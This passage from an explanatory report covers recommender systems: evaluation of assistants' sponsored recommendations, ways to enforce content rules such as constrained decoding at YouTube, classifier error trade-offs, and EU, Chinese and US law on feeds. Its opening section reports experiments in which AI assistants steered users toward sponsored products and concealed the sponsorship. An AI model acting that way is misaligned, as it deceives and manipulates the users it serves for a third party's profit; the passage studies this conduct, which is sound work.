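The study has limits. Twelve experts in film, books and food rated 70 to 80 scenarios each, which is barely enough to cover the 847 scenarios once. The high agreement it reports between raters must therefore come from the few scenarios that more than one expert rated, unless the paper leaves some ratings out. The user profiles were scripted, so the experts judged what an imaginary user would want, and no real user could disagree with them. The models are also several generations old.

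A bigger gap for shopping is that none of the four questions about intent covers who profits from a recommendation. A sponsored pan that meets every stated requirement would score well even if the assistant had passed over an equally good one at half the price.

Replacing the experts with a language model creates other problems, including errors that would not be visible in a published table of results. Two such errors occurred in early versions of Maier and colleagues' rebuild of the flight experiment. In the first version, the judging model used up its text limit on reasoning before it gave a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7 percent, instead of the roughly 65 percent they expected from the original results. In another, the judge could read the assistant's private reasoning, found the word "sponsoring" there and concluded that the user had been told. This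 lowered the measured rate of concealed sponsorship to 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original study.

Choosing the sponsored products at random avoids much of this. A tester can then count how often the sponsored product is chosen, without needing an expert or a model to judge which product was best. In the book experiment, sponsored books were chosen 41 percentage points more often than chance when the assistant tried to persuade. But only someone who controls the assistant's instructions can run this test, and for a live shopping assistant that is the company selling the ads.

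## 2022 to 2026: content rules and law

A reward lets a recommender trade one goal against another, such as likes against watch time or relevance against profit. Some content rules should not be traded in this way. A recommender should not show a recalled saucepan or a video that promotes self-harm, even if the user would click on it and the platform would profit. Legislators increasingly decide what such rules must achieve.

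### Four places to enforce a rule

Suppose the four-product shop recalls its trail shoes (A1) because the soles come off. It can delete them from the catalogue, lower their reward, stop the generator from writing their ID, or remove them from the finished list.

| Where the rule acts | What it guarantees | What it costs | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | Nobody sees a deleted item | Wasted outputs, and no exceptions for particular users | Almost at once |
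| Reward | Nothing about any single item, only a lower share overall | Further training, perhaps some accuracy | Gradually, as training continues |
| Generation step | Every output is on the allowed list | Building and storing the list, and a little time per token | When engineers rebuild the list |
| Finished list | No forbidden item or combination gets through | Wasted outputs, and sometimes too few items to show | Almost at once |

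Deleting the shoes from the table that converts IDs into products doesn't change the generator, which keeps producing A1 to no effect. Deletion also removes the shoes for every user, so it suits a recall but not a rule that protects only children.

Lowering an item's reward makes the model recommend it less often, but doesn't rule it out. Kuaishou's reward for limiting content farms cut their exposure by only about a tenth, which may be acceptable when the goal is to limit exposure, but not when the item is a dangerous shoe. The lower reward can also make the model recommend the road shoes (A2) less often, because they share a first token with the recalled pair.

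A filter on the finished list can compare the items with one another, so it can enforce a rule such as "no more than two dieting videos in ten". But the generator may use all its computation on forbidden items and leave nothing to show, as Su, Katsman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vectorizing the Trie*. If it generates 70 candidates and each independently has a 2 percent chance of being allowed, the chance that none is allowed is 0.98⁷⁰, or 24 percent. Real candidates resemble one another, so they are more likely to all be forbidden.

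### Blocking tokens as the generator writes

Constrained generation avoids this waste. Engineers store the allowed IDs in a prefix tree, where each path from root to leaf spells out one ID. Before the generator picks each token, the system looks up which tokens continue a path in the tree and blocks the rest. A first token stays available if at least one allowed ID begins with it.

This can distort the recommendations. Suppose a customer's history gives shoes (A) a probability of 0.6 and cookware (B) 0.4. Within shoes, the recalled trail shoes have 90 percent of the probability and the road shoes have 10 percent. The saucepan (B2) is the only pan in stock and has all of B's probability.

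| Product | Before the recall | Token-by-token blocking | Removal from the full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail shoes (A1) | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Road shoes (A2) | 6% | 60% | 13% |
| Saucepan (B2) | 40% | 40% | 87% |

Token-by-token blocking doesn't affect the choice between A and B, because A still leads to an allowed product. The generator picks A 60 percent of the time and then has to recommend the road shoes, the only allowed product left. Removing the trail shoes from the full distribution instead leaves 0.06 for the road shoes and 0.40 for the saucepan. Dividing each by their total of 0.46 gives 13 percent for the road shoes and 87 percent for the saucepan. Token-by-token blocking therefore recommends the road shoes more often than the saucepan, even though this customer was far more interested in the saucepan.

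In *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*, Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) prove that the worst-case distortion grows with the probability the model gives to forbidden items. Their correction works like this:

1. Generate an item with token-by-token blocking.
2. At each step, record how much of the model's original probability went to allowed tokens, and multiply these shares together.
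3. Accept the item with a probability equal to that product. Otherwise, start again.

For the road shoes, the shares are 1 at the first step and 0.1 at the second, so the system accepts them one time in ten. It always accepts the saucepan. A single attempt therefore yields the road shoes with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the saucepan with probability 0.4, which restores the right proportions. Each recommendation takes an average of 1/0.46, or about 2.2, attempts. To limit the delay, the method stops after a set number of attempts and uses an approximation.

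Recommenders that use beam search can avoid most of the distortion with less computation, because they rank items instead of drawing them at random. If the system blocks forbidden tokens but keeps the model's original probabilities for the others, the road shoes score 0.06 and the saucepan 0.40, so the saucepan ranks first. LinkedIn does this in a system that suggests job candidates to recruiters. In *Efficient Wide-Beam Generative Retrieval with Model-Native Trie Decoding and Shared-Context Attention*, Jhaveri, Mor and colleagues (2026) explain that rescaling each step separately would change how candidates from different branches compare.

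The search also has to be wide enough to keep B after the first token. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* that beam search can miss many relevant items even when nothing is forbidden and the model's probabilities are perfect. It can find the best item but drop other good ones because their first tokens score low. LinkedIn's system can keep up to 1,800 partial IDs at once.

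### A prefix tree at YouTube

Checking a tree at every token used to be slow. The chips that run large models work best on big, regular blocks of data, and following a tree from branch to branch makes them wait for memory. Su and colleagues turned the tree into a table for YouTube. The row for each partial ID lists the allowed next tokens and the row to go to after each one. For the first two tokens, where most combinations are possible, a simpler yes-or-no table is faster.

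They tested this on a 3-billion-parameter generator restricted to about 20 million videos from the previous seven days, out of a full catalogue of between 100 million and a billion.

| Method of checking | Added time per token | Added share of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Tree in the main processor's memory | 31.3 ms | 239% |
| Search through a sorted list, all tokens | 34.1 ms | 260% |
| Same search, 50 most probable tokens only | 1.56 ms | 11.9% |
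| Compressed list that wrongly accepts some IDs | 12.3 ms | 94% |
| YouTube's table | 0.033 ms | 0.25% |

In a live test, every video the generator proposed met the seven-day rule. Views of videos less than a week old rose by 5.1 percent and the click rate by 0.15 percent. User satisfaction rose by 0.15 percent in one group of users that the company considers strategically important. The test added the generator as a new source of candidates, so these gains can't be attributed to the constraint alone. This doesn't affect the compliance and speed figures, which show that a strict rule need not slow a very large feed.

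Engineers build the table of allowed videos offline, so if a video becomes illegal, the platform has to delete it or filter it out until the next rebuild. Because the table lists only allowed videos, banning a handful from a catalogue of a billion would require listing nearly the whole catalogue. By the paper's formula, that could take 72 gigabytes, whereas a table of twenty million videos takes up to about 1.5 gigabytes on each chip. Constrained generation therefore suits a short allowed list, such as videos approved for young children, better than a short list of bans.

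### When the label is wrong

YouTube's rule concerned upload dates, which the company knows exactly. Many other content rules require judgement, such as whether a video glorifies an eating disorder, and no large platform can have people watch every video. Instead, a classifier scores each video and the system blocks those above a threshold, so perfect compliance means only that the generator recommended no videos the classifier flagged.

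Suppose 10,000 out of a million new videos break a rule. A classifier with a low threshold catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Raising the threshold reduces the wrong flags to 0.2 percent of the rest, but the classifier then catches 70 percent of the videos that break the rule.

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless share of blocked videos |
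|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19,800 | 69% |
| High | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1,980 | 22% |

At the low threshold, the classifier is right about 98 percent of harmless videos, but there are 99 times as many harmless videos as harmful ones, so most of the videos it blocks are harmless. At the high threshold, the platform blocks about 17,800 fewer harmless videos but lets through 2,000 more harmful ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the rule. A platform might be willing to wrongly block many harmless videos to keep out instructions for suicide, but very few to keep out rude jokes.

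These mistakes affect some people more than others. Stray and colleagues warned about racial and gender bias. A classifier can also confuse people who use similar words for opposite purposes, such as someone describing their recovery from an eating disorder and someone promoting one.

When a classifier wrongly blocks a video, the error is hard to find in the logs because nobody saw the video or reacted to it. Platforms can estimate how many videos were wrongly blocked by having people review a random sample of the blocked ones. If the classifier's label is instead part of the reward used to train the recommender, a wrong label can also affect how the recommender treats similar videos that were labelled correctly.

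Under Articles 17 and 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, a platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking the law or its own terms must tell the person who posted it why and let them contest the decision. These duties suit deletions and filters but not training rewards, because training makes a whole kind of video less likely to be recommended without anyone deciding about a particular one.

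### What the Digital Services Act requires of a feed

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) became law in 2022. It has applied to the largest services since 2023 and to most other platforms since 2024. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU count as "very large" and have extra duties.

| Article | Applies to | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms, except small firms | Explain in its terms the main parameters of its recommender and why some count more than others. If it offers several versions of a feed, let users switch easily from the feed itself |
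| 28 | Platforms open to minors, except small firms | Ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess every year what serious risks its service creates, including through its recommender |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Reduce those risks, for example by adapting the recommender |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling |

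Article 27 is easier to apply to the old weighted score than to a system like OneRec, whose priorities also depend on the choice of training sessions, the reward model and the final selection. The Act doesn't require a platform to publish the weights.

Article 38 affects the design more directly. A generator that takes a person's last 256 videos as input can't serve someone who has opted out of profiling, so the platform needs either a different input, such as that day's popular videos, or a separate system.

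These rights cover the choice between versions of a feed, and neither article requires a platform to follow a specific request, such as removing a topic on Instagram. Even the choice of version can have little effect if the app doesn't save it. In October 2025, after the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let users keep a feed without profiling instead of returning them to the profiled one. Meta said it would appeal and objected that European regulators, not national courts, should handle such questions.

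In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on how platforms can meet Article 28 of the Digital Services Act. According to Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, they advise platforms, among other things, to adapt recommenders to reduce minors' exposure to harmful content and to switch off by default features that encourage excessive use. They also advise platforms to give what children explicitly say they want priority over signals from their behaviour. A generator trained mainly on watch time prioritises the behavioural signals instead. The guidelines aren't binding in themselves, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies with the Act.

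### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission issued several preliminary findings about recommenders and related features. A company can reply to preliminary findings before the Commission decides whether the company broke the law.

On 6 February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act (DSA). *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system". In the Commission's preliminary view, TikTok did not adequately assess how these features could harm users' wellbeing. According to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*, the Commission wants TikTok to remove infinite scroll, introduce effective screen-time breaks and adapt its recommender. The Commission considered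 the existing time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, puts the maximum fine at 6 percent of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The company reportedly hoped for a turnover of $186 billion in 2025, which would make the maximum fine about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them.

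In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) names personalised recommendation algorithms among the features at issue. On 24 July the Commission told TikTok that its accounts for minors weren't safe enough. Applying the guidelines, it said TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users in the For You feed. This is an item-level rule based on who posted the video, so a platform that knows its users' ages can enforce it in the catalogue or the generation step.

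The finding of 6 November is harder to comply with. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends. When those videos are about sadness, isolation or body image, this can create "rabbit holes" that damage the mental health of minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission faults both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its efforts to reduce it.

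Each sad video may be acceptable on its own, and the harm comes from repetition, so the system has to take account of what the user has already seen. A prefix tree can't solve this problem, and neither can a reward that scores one video at a time, like the P-Score Kuaishou uses. The system could cap the number of sad videos per list or per day, or lower a video's score as similar ones accumulate. This is feasible, since Meta already counts recent videos on a topic to stop a requested interest from flooding a feed. Labelling sadness reliably and choosing the limit remain difficult. A cap that is too strict would also take videos away from someone who finds comfort in them after a death.

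TikTok told the legal news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented how its platform works. It also pointed to the control it gives users. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, cites Amnesty International research in which a child's account went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in less than an hour. This is evidence of how fast the feed can narrow, but not of how many children have that experience or how much it harms them.

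Dittmer also criticises the Act for relying on platforms' own reports about risks, which means regulators have to prove that a company's measures fall short without having first set clear standards. The objection is persuasive because an engineer told to "adapt your recommender" doesn't know which term in the reward to change, or by how much.

### Two proposals for stricter European rules

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would make some of the guidelines on minors binding. As Galissaire describes it, Article 9 would bar social media and video platforms from using designs likely to encourage compulsive use by minors, and it names autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and notifications that pull minors back. Other provisions cover recommenders. The protections would apply to every user unless the provider has established that the person is over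 18, so a platform would need either a way to check ages or a safer feed for everyone.

The Digital Fairness Act followed on 11 November. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it. The Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

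Article 10 of the proposal would prohibit interfaces that deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms. Article 10 would cover any trader with an online interface, so it could apply to a shop's chat assistant that secretly favours a sponsor.

The proposal also regulates addictive design features. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) highlight a related clarification that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law has traditionally focused on purchases. If companies must also not distort a user's decision to keep scrolling, the moreish feed in Kleinberg and colleagues' model could be a consumer-law problem even when nobody buys anything.

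Industry and campaigners object for opposing reasons. In October, before the text came out, Peters (2026) reported the view of the technology industry association CCIA that the EU should enforce the laws it has, in *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns*. The laws do overlap, since one autoplay feature could fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act and consumer law at once. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of the campaign group European Digital Rights argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much to users. The weaknesses the Commission described in TikTok's time-management tools support that concern.

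### China's rules on recommendation algorithms

Kuaishou and Taobao work under a law written specifically for recommenders. China's Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations took effect on 1 March 2022. They require a platform to

- offer an option that doesn't target personal characteristics, or an easy way to switch recommendations off
- let users select or delete the tags it uses to personalise their recommendations
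- avoid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending
- keep illegal and harmful keywords out of users' interest tags
- register the algorithm with the authorities if it can influence public opinion.

The right to delete tags resembles Instagram's editable list of interests. It is simple to honour in a system like RecGPT, which writes a customer's interests in words, but harder in a generator that reads raw viewing history and has no "gossip" tag to delete. The platform would instead have to remove gossip videos from the input or block them in the output.

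The Provisions also require platforms to present content that reflects "mainstream values" in prominent places such as home pages and lists of trending topics. As well as keeping banned content out, a platform therefore has to reserve places or raise scores for content that the state favours, whatever the user wants. The fines, at most 100,000 yuan (roughly $14,000), are trivial for a large company, but regulators can also order a service to stop updating its content.

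### Feeds and free speech in the United States

The United States has no national equivalent of the DSA. States have passed their own laws, and families, school districts and state governments have sued. Dittmer writes that recent high-profile cases against Meta and TikTok gave campaigners new hope after years of deadlock in Congress.

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, is the most direct attempt to change a recommender. It prohibits "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. The term covers most feeds that choose posts using information about the user or their past behaviour. The law would therefore rule out the main input to a generator like OneRec, which is the user's past behaviour. A platform can still show a minor posts from accounts they follow in chronological order. As passed, the law applied at first only when a company knew that a user was a minor, but from January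 2027 it requires companies to make a reasonable effort to determine age.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued, arguing that choosing which posts to show is speech protected by the First Amendment. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, let most of the law stand, including its restriction on feeds, because whether a feed counts as speech depends on how it works.

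In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own content standards to a feed, but it declined to rule on algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online". Under this distinction, a platform that trains its generator only on watch time has a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than one that includes a content rule in the generator's reward.

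The argument that a feed is speech can also work against a platform. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. Another appeals court, the Third Circuit, let the case proceed, reasoning that if the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, Section 230 didn't cover them.
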